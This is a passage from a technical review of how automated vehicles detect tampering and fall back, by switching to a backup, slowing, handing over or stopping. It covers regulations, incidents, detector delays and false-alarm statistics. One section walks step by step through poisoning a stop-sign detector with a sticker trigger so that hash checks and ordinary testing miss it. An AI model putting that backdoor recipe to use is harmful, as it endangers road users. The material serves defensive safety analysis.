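| 20 s | 3.5 m | 1.9 m |
| 60 s | 10 m | 17 m |

A car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side would reach the edge of its lane in a little over four seconds if it had both errors. If it also lost its wheel-speed readings, it would have to calculate its speed from the accelerometer. *Wheel-GINS* (2025) gives the accelerometer bias of the same cheap sensor as 0.01 metres per second squared, which would add 18 metres of error along the road after a minute.

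Better gyroscopes slow the drift, but Kurda (2025), in *Odyssey*, notes that it can't be eliminated without measurements to known landmarks. A working camera also helps. *BEV-ODOM2* (2025), which estimates motion from camera images, had a median sideways error of 0.33 to 0.37 metres after 10 seconds on recordings from Oxford. It counts a position as usable if the error stays below 1.83 metres, half the width of a lane. That limit is too loose for driving, because a car that far from the centre of its lane has half its width in the next one.

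The car therefore needs a time limit for driving on estimates. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) reports that a simulated tractor kept tracking its position through 20 seconds without satellites, but does not give the size of the error at the end. The paper acknowledges that a real vehicle needs a documented drift limit before its software can determine when to require a new position fix.

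### When a switch makes things worse

A switch improves safety only if the backup is intact. DeLorean's backup is its store of past states, which a slow attack can corrupt before the alarm. The system records states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. After an alarm, it discards the current window and uses the one before. The researchers made each window long enough to detect a slow GPS attack within it, but an attack can straddle two windows. Suppose the windows are 15 seconds long, the attack starts at second 10 and the alarm comes at second 24. DeLorean discards everything after second 15 and starts from the end of the previous window, whose last five seconds contain false positions. Going back by the longest possible detection delay, here to second 9, would be safer but would cause more drift.

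The backup must also not share the main system's weakness. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a patch on the vehicle ahead that makes openpilot overestimate the distance to it. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but only 19% of accidents when it used the same falsified distance as openpilot.

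A backup system with independent data can still cause accidents if it drives badly. Chen and colleagues also tested a neural network that took over the controls and received only correct sensor data. It cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but accidents in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%.

A backup only helps if it is ready when the alarm is raised. Chen and colleagues note that some cars disable emergency braking while driver assistance is on. A backup that has to load its model after the alarm is also unavailable at first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds. Perception Simplex avoids this delay by running both detectors all the time, which is practical because the simple one needs only 7 milliseconds per scan on average.

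Finally, an attacker must not be able to tamper with the switch. Someone who controls the driving computer could raise the function monitor's limits until no disagreement counted as inconsistent, and the backup would never take over. *SpecGuard* doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that its recovery software runs in a trusted part of the system and treats attacks on software as out of scope. An attacker might also exploit the switch without changing it. For example, they could place an odd object at the roadside to trigger the anomaly monitor, and if the backup can't read signs, the car could miss the next stop sign.

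Even intact safeguards can interfere with each other. In Chen's tests with combined attacks on distance and steering, a simulated driver acting alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and a check that blocks extreme commands lowered the figure to 50–52%. The check seems a more likely cause than emergency braking, which Chen and colleagues blame for overriding the driver. The driver and the check without emergency braking prevented only 38% of accidents, and the check may have blocked some of the driver's emergency manoeuvres.

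### Switching back

The QCar returns to its primary module as soon as the digests match. Perception Simplex releases the brakes once Apollo detects the obstacle again. Both rules keep interruptions short, but a quick return can make the car switch back and forth.

The neural-network backup in Chen's study can return control to openpilot while an attack is still under way. It takes over when a cumulative-sum test on the difference between its commands and openpilot's raises an alarm, but it gives up control after a single time step (0.01 seconds) in which the difference is below the allowance b. In an invented example where b is 0.1, the threshold is 1 and the difference during an attack is 0.3, the sum rises by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per step, so the backup takes over after six steps. If the two sets of commands then happen to agree for one step, openpilot regains control with the sum reset to zero,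 and the false data steers the car for at least another six steps.

Each switch between systems can also jolt the car. If one system places the car 0.3 metres left of the lane centre and the other places it 0.3 metres right, every switch looks like a sudden 0.6-metre error that the steering has to correct.

The usual remedy is to make it harder to return to the main system than to leave it, for example by requiring five seconds without a flag before switching back. How well this works depends on the detector's false-positive rate. With BARE-AI's rate of 3% at 20 frames per second, and assuming independent errors, the car waits 33 seconds on average for five clean seconds, then soon switches to the backup again. It spends about 95% of the time on the backup, even with no attack. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that share falls to about 10%.

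Returning to a distrusted sensor is riskier still. The longer a car has driven on estimates, the more uncertain its estimated position becomes, and the larger the GPS error it has to tolerate when the signal comes back. The tractor's software raises one of its uncertainty settings elevenfold over 20 seconds without a satellite signal. An attacker who stops sending false positions and resumes later may therefore find it easier to get one accepted. Before relying on GPS again, the car could use its cameras or LiDAR to check its position against mapped landmarks.

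Earlier versions of the Dependability Cage leave the decision to a person. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes five driving modes, including an emergency stop and limited autonomous driving, which a remote safety driver can request. In *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023), only the remote operator can choose the next mode after the vehicle enters fail-safe mode. This prevents rapid switching between modes and gives someone time to look for the cause, but the vehicle may have to stay where it stopped until an operator responds.

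## Slowing, handing over or stopping

A car with no backup that can finish the trip has to slow down, hand control to a person, pull over or stop where it is. These responses depend on different parts of the car:

| Response | What must still work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drive more slowly | Perception, steering and brakes | Compromised software keeps driving |
| Hand over to the driver | A few more seconds of safe driving | The driver isn't ready |
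| Hand over to a remote operator | Cameras and a network connection | Nobody answers in time |
| Stop at the roadside | Steering, and a view to the side and rear | A collision on the way there |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane | Other traffic hits the car or can't get past |

Slowing down helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 metres from 25 km/h. Slowing down doesn't correct the software, though. If an attacker had swapped the label for stop signs with another, the car would still cross the junction without stopping, only more slowly.

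Stopping in lane requires the least from the car, so it may be the only option left when little of the software can be trusted, but it leaves the car in the path of traffic, which is the worst place to stop.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this sequence for automated lane keeping, which drives a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. The driver may look away but has to remain available. When the system detects a failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation, it must do the following:

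1. It immediately issues a transition demand, a visible signal with a sound or vibration that tells the driver to take over.
2. It escalates the warning within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver hasn't responded, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand began. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for no more than 4 metres per second squared.

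The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest. If it can change lanes safely, that may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It normally waits at least three seconds before starting the lane change, and aims not to make approaching vehicles brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared.

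The system keeps driving during the transition demand. If it holds its speed for the full 10 seconds, the distances are:

| Speed | During the demand | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

This is reasonable after a minor fault but much too slow for tampering like the bit flips that made openpilot steer right, which caused a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average.

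Regulation 157 lets the car start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder after a "severe" failure. The manufacturer declares which failures count as severe, so it strongly influences how the car responds to a tampering alarm. The failure of a single sensor doesn't count unless something else also makes driving unsafe. A blinded camera alone could therefore lead to the 10-second demand, while a compromised control unit would be a good candidate for an immediate stop.

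The rules for resuming are stricter than the QCar's. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, lane keeping switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the next engine start. The car also can't move off without manual input.

These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the rules that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026.

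### What the 2026 rules leave open

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with someone in the driver's seat. In June 2026, the same forum approved rules for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. The rules are not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to the draft, Regulation 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them do.

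There is also a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country must then put the regulation through its own national process. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

The new rules require a car to reach a "mitigated risk condition" in certain situations, but they don't specify how it should do so or where it should stop. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

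This flexibility is deliberate. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the car is safe) and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests. That makes sense, because no single stopping place is right for every road, but learning from bad stops then depends on good reporting. The standards body SAE found a gap in the reporting rules. According to the summary of SAE's paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre, if the car reached the required condition.

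The drafters are still discussing other parts of the fallback. In October, Canada, three European countries and a safety group proposed that the system reduce its control gradually during a handover and take it back if the car isn't under safe control, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper from the same month suggests considering requirements for what the car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

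### How Autoware picks a stop

Autoware, the open-source driving software, makes this choice in a component called the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) handler. Its documentation describes three manoeuvres: pulling over, a comfortable stop and an emergency stop. Other components regularly report which ones are available. The handler looks for the mildest one that is available and enabled, starting with pulling over. It can switch to a stronger one if the current manoeuvre becomes unavailable.

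However, pulling over and the comfortable stop are off by default, so every serious fault leads to an emergency stop until developers enable them. An emergency stop also follows if the handler receives no availability report for half a second.

The default settings limit deceleration to 1.0 metre per second squared for a comfortable stop and 2.5 for an emergency stop, and also limit how quickly braking builds up. With these settings, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second would need roughly 66 metres for a comfortable stop and 28 for an emergency stop. Even the emergency limit is lower than the 4 metres per second squared in Regulation 157.

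The handler's choice depends on which manoeuvres are available, not on whether the cause was a fault or an attack. Developers who add a tampering detector would therefore have to decide which manoeuvres each alarm rules out. For example, if the detector finds altered planning software, pulling over should no longer count as available, because the altered software would have to plan that manoeuvre.

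### RAIL's partial interventions

A car can also respond to an alarm by correcting its driving without ending the trip. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a system called RAIL that does this. It combines three warning signs, each with a score r from 0 to 1:

- The car's path curves differently from the planned path, which could mean altered steering commands.
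- The time to a collision is short.
- The LiDAR readings look unlike normal ones.

The combined risk score is:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 r_curve)(1 − 0.4 r_collision)(1 − 0.3 r_LiDAR)

With scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the risk is 1 − 0.76 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.41. RAIL intervenes above 0.3. It selects a "shield", such as a limit on speed or a bias towards braking, and blends its output with the driving network's command:

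final command = (1 − α) × network's command + α × shield's command

The shield's share of control, α, grows with the risk. If the network outputs a steering value of 0.4, the shield outputs 0, and α is 0.75, the car steers at 0.1. A person can override the result at any time. RAIL learns which shield to use partly from whether a person had to take over soon afterwards.

Wasif and colleagues write that one high-confidence warning is enough to raise the score. With their weights, though, only the collision score can push the risk above the threshold by itself, because the steering and LiDAR scores can each add at most 0.3, which equals the threshold. Altered steering on an empty road might therefore go uncorrected until a collision is close.

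They tested RAIL in the MetaDrive simulator against other learned driving systems. In one attack, false values of up to half the full range altered steering or acceleration for five seconds out of every thirty. In the other, a phantom obstacle appeared four metres ahead on the same schedule. The table compares RAIL with HAIM, the strongest of the alternatives at completing trips under attack:

| Attack and system | Trips completed | Attacked trips with a human takeover | Attacked trips ending in a crash or off the road |
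|---|---|---|---|
| Altered commands, HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| Altered commands, RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| Phantom obstacle, HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| Phantom obstacle, RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

RAIL halved the number of takeovers under altered commands, which would matter to an operator who supervises many cars. However, the first and last columns add up to 127% for HAIM in the first row. They shouldn't exceed 100%, because a completed trip is supposed to have no crash. Either the two columns cover different sets of trips or one of them is wrong.

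The test also favoured RAIL by inserting the false commands before its safety layer, which could then correct them. An attacker on a real CAN bus could alter the command after that layer. None of the other systems in the attack tests was designed to respond to intrusions, so the results don't show whether blending works better than slowing down or stopping. RAIL is also far from ready for the road. Even without an attack, it averaged 0.75 collisions or lane departures per trip in MetaDrive, compared with 0.03 for a human expert.

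### The Cruise pull-over

Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in lane because the car has to move while something is wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

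Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to get out of traffic. Its sensors briefly detected the woman's legs, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person. The taxi made its final stop only when it detected abnormal wheel motion. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

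No attacker was involved, and the brakes and steering worked. The software misjudged the collision and chose a manoeuvre that would have suited a different kind of collision. A tampering alarm creates a similar problem, because the car has to use perception that may be wrong to choose a stopping place. If the alarm concerns perception, the car is usually better off staying put after it stops, at least until a person or an independent sensor has checked around and under it.

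### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

A driverless car that stays put can obstruct traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But the outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in stages.

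Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution when a single car meets a broken traffic light, but it works badly when hundreds of cars send requests at once, because they all rely on the same staff. A fallback that depends on remote help needs enough staff for the busiest hour, or a second fallback for when nobody answers.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker who wants to block a road can trigger a car's fallback by making it detect a problem, without taking control of the steering. In 2023, activists in San Francisco did this to driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped and stayed there until someone removed the cones.

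Software gives attackers more ways to trigger a fallback. Changing one byte anywhere in a protected file sets off a hash check, whereas making a car run a stop sign requires knowing which entries in the label table to swap. In Autoware, an attacker who can block messages between modules could force an emergency stop by suppressing the availability report for half a second. On a car with lane keeping under Regulation 157, a false signal that the driver has unbuckled the seat belt could trigger a transition demand.

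An attacker can provoke some stops without access to the car that stops. In *SECREDAS*, a project on communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who alters the position that one car broadcasts. The false position makes that car seem dangerously close to another car nearby and can trigger the second car's emergency braking. The message still carries a valid digital signature because the attacker changes the data before the transmitter signs it.

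An attacker who triggers an alarm that makes the car brake hard on a motorway may cause a crash without defeating any of the car's defences.

### A thousand cars at once

Alarms in different cars often share a cause. If a company sends out an update and forgets to add the new digests to the baseline, every car that installs the update will raise an alarm at its next check. An attacker who breaks into the update server could trigger the same alarms deliberately.

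A simple formula gives the wait for remote help. If N cars stop at the same moment, and m operators need h minutes for each car, the last car waits about:

N × h / m

If 1,000 cars stop at once and each needs 2 minutes of help from a remote operator, 50 operators would take 40 minutes to help them all, and the average wait would be about 20 minutes. These numbers are invented, but the wait would be long for any company that staffs its control room for a normal day. Some of the stopped cars would also block buses, ambulances and the staff who drive out to move the cars.

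Lane-keeping cars under Regulation 157 would cause less of this kind of blockage, since each has a driver who can move it. Driverless cars are harder to move, especially if the attacker has also cut their network connection.

Automatic warnings can spread the disruption further. In the SECREDAS design, a car that detects false data can warn others through roadside equipment, which may also send the traffic lights a request to turn red or flash orange. An attacker who provokes an alarm in one car could therefore slow down a whole junction. If the system detects an attack on a car's own driving systems, it can delete the keys that car uses to sign messages. An attacker might exploit this to stop a healthy car from sending signed messages.

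### Confirmation, stages and limits on remote commands

The first defence is to require a second detector to confirm the alarm, so that a person who wants to provoke a stop has to fool both. Suppose two detectors each flag 1% of normal samples and miss 5% of attack samples, and their errors are independent. If the car responds only when both raise an alarm, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, but the miss rate rises to nearly 10%.

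SECREDAS applies this idea to messages from other vehicles by checking them against the receiving car's own sensors. If a message reports a vehicle where the sensors detect none, the system classifies that vehicle as a ghost. Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested their defences at a junction in Helmond in the Netherlands, with a driver responsible for safety throughout. The warnings appeared on the drivers' displays, so the demonstration doesn't show how a driverless car would respond to them.

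A car shouldn't always wait for a second detector to confirm an alarm. After a label swap, a behavioural detector might never confirm the hash mismatch, and the car wouldn't respond. Hashing a small file again takes only milliseconds and rules out a reading error. If the mismatch remains, the car can restore the file and drive cautiously until someone investigates. An attacker who changed one random byte would then achieve very little.

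Staged responses make the remaining false alarms less disruptive. After one unconfirmed warning, the car might limit its speed and increase its following distance. After a second, it might drive to the next safe stopping place. It would brake immediately in its lane only if it were already steering wrongly or could no longer detect what was ahead. But a real attack has longer to do damage while the car moves through the stages. If an attack on steering is fast, the car must be able to go straight to the last stage, as Regulation 157 allows for severe failures.

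Remote commands need their own limits because one command can reach the whole fleet. The British paper on remote support distinguishes remote driving, remote assistance, fleet management and "remote termination", which disables automated driving until someone withdraws the command. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper proposes agreeing on these categories first and leaves open whether new requirements should follow.

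The obvious limits on a termination command are technical. A car could accept the command only with a valid signature, and require approval from two people if it covers more than a few cars. The server could send the command to a small group of cars first and pause if too many stop in unsafe places. The command could also have each car drive to a safe stopping place before automated driving shuts off, which would make a stolen key less useful for blocking tunnels and railway crossings. These delays would be a problem if an attacker were already steering the cars, but the compromised software might ignore a remote command anyway. The car would then need an onboard component that can apply the brakes without relying on that software.

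## Detection delay and false alarms compared

A fallback can only be as prompt and as reliable as the alarm that triggers it. This table collects the results for each kind of tampering, with an empty cell where the published account gives no figure:

| What was altered | Detector | Delay | False positives | Misses | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration files | SHA-256 check (Tsai and colleagues) | 0.030 s | | 0% | One-tenth-scale car |
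| Weights in memory | HASHTAG (Javaheripi and Koushanfar) | | 0% | 0% | Image classifiers |
| Weights in memory (exponent bits) | BARE-AI (Rahaman and colleagues) | | 2–3% | 1–2% | Workstation |
| Depth camera, by laser | Random forest (Tsai and colleagues) | | 22% or 3.98% | 11% or 0% | One-tenth-scale car |
| GPS position | Neural network (Abrar and colleagues) | 10 s | 0.21% | 0.12% | One-tenth-scale rover |
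| Steering signal | Control invariants (Choi and colleagues) | 0.1 s | None in 20 missions | 0% | Rover |
| Messages on the CAN bus | Tesla's checks and log analysis | | | | Cars on public roads |
| Nothing (staged scenes) | Function and anomaly monitors (Aslam and colleagues) | | | | Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park |

Each detector faced a different attack, so the table can't be used to rank them. The 0.030-second detection delay is close to the best case for a periodic check. The 0.21% false alarm rate for detecting false GPS positions is based on one false alarm in about 480 judgements, so the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. At one sample per second, that would mean 42 false alarms an hour instead of 8.

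Of the 203 articles that Solaas and colleagues reviewed, 33 reported a false-positive rate and only 18 a detection delay. The delays ranged from 0.06 milliseconds to 6 seconds, but the studies probably didn't all measure the same thing. At a common CAN bus speed of 500 kilobits per second, a full message takes about 0.2 milliseconds to transmit, so the 0.06 milliseconds is presumably just the computing time after the message arrives. None of the reviewed studies used recordings of real-world attacks.

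### What each detector can catch

| Tampering | Hash check on stored files | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altered file | Yes, at the next check | Only if the behaviour it monitors changes |
| File altered and restored between checks | No | Only if the behaviour it monitors changes in the meantime |
| Bits flipped in memory | Only if it also hashes the copy in memory | Usually, if the flips do a lot of damage |
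| Falsified message or command | No | If it conflicts with the car's motion or other data |
| Blinded sensor | No | Often, but with many false flags in the laser test |
| Model poisoned before signing | No | Rarely |

The two detectors complement each other well in most rows. The last row is the exception, because the hash matches and the car drives normally until the attacker makes it misbehave.

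### A model poisoned before signing

A manufacturer signs a finished model with a secret key so that each car can verify where the file came from. If someone corrupts the model before this step, the manufacturer signs the corrupted version and stores its digest as the baseline. One way to do this is to train a backdoor into the network, which makes it fail only when a particular trigger appears. With stop signs, it could work like this:

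1. The attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data, labelled "speed limit".
2. The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs correctly, but to read any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit.
3. The developers test the network on ordinary photographs. None of them shows the sticker, so the accuracy looks normal.
4. The manufacturer computes the digest, signs the model and sends it to the cars.
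5. Every hash check passes, because the weights are exactly the ones the manufacturer approved.
6. The attacker puts a sticker on a real stop sign, and the cars drive past it.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a traffic-sign detector with this kind of backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). The backdoor still caused errors after they retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs, so a carmaker that adapts a supplier's network could inherit a backdoor.

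A hash check can even keep the backdoor in place. If a mechanic replaced the poisoned weights with clean ones but left the baseline unchanged, a car that followed the QCar's procedure would detect a mismatch and restore the poisoned file.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. If a mark that resembles the trigger appears by chance on a share q of stop signs, the probability that n test photographs include at least one is:

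1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one sign in a million carries the mark, a set of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of including a marked sign. Even if it does, the developers would see one wrong answer among 10,000, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

As with the label swap, an anomaly detector that monitors speed, steering and braking has nothing to flag. BARE-AI wouldn't help either, because the profile it needs from a clean network would come from the poisoned one.

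Tsai and colleagues list data poisoning, tampered models and compromised software suppliers among the threats to self-driving cars. They suggest defences such as tracing where data came from, validating models and having several models decide by consensus, but they don't test any of these against poisoning.

Tracing the training data helps developers find out who added a photograph. Hashing it is less useful, because a matching digest proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone recorded the digest, not that the labels were right.

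Consensus is more promising if the models are independent. Two networks trained on the same photographs could both learn the backdoor, and so could a backup module. A network trained on data from another source, or a map of known stop signs, would be more likely to reveal the error.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

How fast a detector needs to be depends on how soon the tampering can cause harm. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls this limit the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give the standard's definition: the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car has to detect the fault and respond within that time:

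detection delay + reaction time ≤ FTTI

The worst delay of a periodic hash check is roughly the check interval T plus the hashing time h, so:

T ≤ FTTI − h − reaction time

If the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is 2 seconds, hashing takes 0.03 seconds and the response takes 0.5 seconds, the car has to start a check at least every 1.47 seconds. Texas Instruments (2024) applies the same principle to one of its microcontroller families, whose self-checks must run often enough for the chip to detect a fault and reach a safe state within the FTTI.

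Choosing the FTTI is harder. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval appropriately but gives very little guidance on how. Engineers can record exactly when they introduce a fault in a test, but Jones and colleagues write that judging when the hazard begins, and therefore when the interval ends, is subjective.

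One proposed method calculates a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed, acceleration and visibility. The hazard begins when the score passes a threshold set for that type of fault and driving situation. The shortest time measured from fault to hazard becomes the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). This makes the measurement repeatable, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

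Defining the interval by the minimum time matters even more for tampering than for accidental faults, because an attacker can wait for the worst possible moment, while a worn component is unlikely to fail just then. A designer who used the average time would leave the car exposed to attacks timed for that moment, which are the most dangerous.

### Metres and seconds before the alarm

The distance a car covers before the alarm is its speed times the detection delay. At 12 metres per second (43 km/h), with checks every five seconds, the car travels 30 metres on average and 60 at worst. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 18 metres. If an attacker swaps the label less than 78 metres from the stop line, the alarm may come too late, even if hashing and switching to the backup take no time. With checks every second, that distance falls to 30 metres.

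Steering faults leave less time. In the openpilot simulations, Zhao and colleagues measured how long two flipped bits took to cause a hazard, which means leaving the lane or getting too close to the vehicle ahead. The first two columns of this table come from their results. The others give the calculated probability that a periodic check catches the flips in time, if the response takes half a second and the hashing time is negligible:

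| Fault | Average time to hazard | Check every 1 s | Check every 3 s | Check every 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers right | 1.32 s | 82% | 27% | 16% |
| Steers left | 2.17 s | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Accelerates and steers right | 3.52 s | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Accelerates | 4.68 s | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Accelerates and steers left | 6.95 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These probabilities are too high because they assume every run took the average time. They also apply only to a check that hashes the weights in memory. On the newer version of openpilot, the acceleration faults took an average of 2.83 seconds to cause a hazard, so a check every three seconds would sometimes be too slow for those as well.

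The physical detectors of Choi and colleagues are fast enough for most of these faults, with delays of 0.1 to 1.1 seconds in tests on real vehicles. The neural network that detects false GPS positions is too slow, with a delay of 10 seconds. The false signal needs some time to take effect, but the car may still be following a false position for at least 3 seconds before the network detects it.

### Counting late alarms as misses

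A miss rate is a poor measure of safety if alarms raised after a crash count as detections. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore counts any detection that takes longer than 0.5 seconds as a miss. The study tests a supervisor that checks a vehicle for various faults in order of priority. Under this rule, the supervisor identified the right fault in 94% of the fault tests on average. It detected high-priority faults sooner and took longer when a fault developed gradually into a hazard. In one test, the vehicle stopped completely 1.07 seconds after detection.

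The same rule would lower the QCar's detection rate from the reported 100%. If edits come at random moments, a check every second would catch 50% of them within 0.5 seconds, and a check every five seconds would catch only 10%. The neural network for detecting false GPS positions would have missed the only attack on which Abrar and colleagues measured its delay.

A fixed limit of half a second is too strict for some attacks, such as a label swap a kilometre from the next stop sign. A better limit would be each attack's fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). Researchers could then report a single figure, the share of attacks detected in time to prevent harm.

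### Why a hash mismatch is rarely chance

A car could hash an untouched file every second for a year without the hash function causing a false alarm. Checking more often therefore shortens the detection delay without adding false alarms, apart from those caused by rare reading errors.

False alarms occur mainly when an authorised update leaves an old baseline digest in place. Their number depends on how often and how carefully the manufacturer updates the software, not on how long the car drives.

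The manufacturer can prevent most of them by putting the new files and their digests in the same signed package. The car then installs both while parked and switches to them together at the next start. If a mismatch still occurs, the car can look up the digest in a signed list of all releases:

- If the digest belongs to a newer release, the baseline is probably out of date.
- If it belongs to an older release, someone may have restored a version with a known weakness.
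- If it isn't on the list, the file is damaged or someone has tampered with it.

This lookup would spare the car an unnecessary fallback after a botched update, as long as the attacker can't alter the list.

### False alarms per hour of driving

An anomaly detector can raise a false alarm on any sample. If the laser detector checked 10 samples per second, or 36,000 an hour, the lower false-positive rate of 3.98% would produce about 1,430 false alarms an hour, or one every 2.5 seconds. The 22% rate would produce about 7,800 an hour.

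An obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flags in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that k normal samples in a row are all flagged is the false-positive rate p to the power k, so the number of false alarms per hour is roughly:

36,000 · pᵏ

With five flags in a row, this gives:

| False-positive rate per sample | Alarm on every flag | Alarm after five flags in a row |
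|---|---|---|
| 3.98% | 1,430 per hour | 0.004 per hour |
| 22% | 7,800 per hour | 17 per hour |

At the lower rate, the rule reduces false alarms from one every few seconds to one every 280 hours, and delays a real alarm by only about half a second. At the higher rate, the car would still get a false alarm every three or four minutes.

Requiring a longer run of flags would reduce false alarms but make real attacks harder to detect. At the higher rate, reducing false alarms to below one per 1,000 hours would take 12 flags in a row. The detector flags only 89.4% of attack samples, so a missed sample would often restart the count during an attack. The average delay would be about 2.7 seconds, longer than the steering faults in openpilot took to cause a hazard.

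### Errors that come in runs

These figures are too optimistic because real detectors' errors aren't independent. If low sun makes one camera frame look abnormal, the next frame will probably look abnormal too. A wet road, a tunnel or a badly calibrated sensor can cause false flags for minutes at a time.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that after each false flag, the next sample is also falsely flagged with probability c. With N samples an hour and a false-positive rate of p, the expected number of runs of at least five false flags is:

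N · p · (1 − c) · c⁴

If c is 0.5, a false-positive rate of 3.98% gives about 45 false alarms an hour instead of 0.004. The share of samples flagged is the same in both cases, so the false-positive rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the detector is usable.

Misses also come in runs. On an empty road, the detector could miss every sample of a laser attack for half a minute, then have very little time to detect the attack once an obstacle appears.

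The only reliable way to find the false-alarm rate is to count false alarms over many hours of normal driving in varied conditions. If a detector raises none in n hours, its true rate is below 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. At 10 samples per second, the normal recordings in the laser dataset would cover 1.25 hours.

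### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed, shows how many alarms are real. For alarms counted per hour, it takes this form:

P(attack | alarm) = a · d / (a · d + F)

Here a is the number of attacks per hour of driving, d is the share of attacks detected, and F is the number of false alarms per hour. Nobody knows the true value of a, so the table uses two invented rates and assumes that the detector catches every attack:

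| False alarms | Real alarms, with one attack per 10,000 hours | Real alarms, with one attack per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 17 per hour | 0.0006% | 0.000006% |
| 0.004 per hour | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| One per 100,000 hours | 91% | 9% |

The first two rows are the laser detector's results with the five-in-a-row rule. The last row is a plausible figure for a hash check with a careful update process, though no study has measured it. With one attack per million hours, only one in 4,000 alarms from the better anomaly detector would be real. An operator who saw that many false alarms would soon ignore them.

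Improving detection hardly changes the chance that an alarm is real. Raising d from 90% to 100% increases the number of real alarms by a ninth, while cutting F to a tenth of its value makes an alarm nearly ten times as likely to be real.

The attack rate also changes over time. If criminals publish a way to break into a car model, attacks on that model may become a thousand times as common within a week. An alarm that would almost certainly have been false a week earlier then warrants a much stronger response. Once operators confirm an attack on any car of that model, they could act on weaker evidence of tampering in the others.

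### Either detector, or both

A car with a hash check and an anomaly detector can start its fallback when either raises an alarm, or only when both do. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the two detectors, and F₁ and F₂ their false alarms per hour. If their errors are independent:

- Either is enough: the miss rate is m₁ · m₂, and there are about F₁ + F₂ false alarms an hour.
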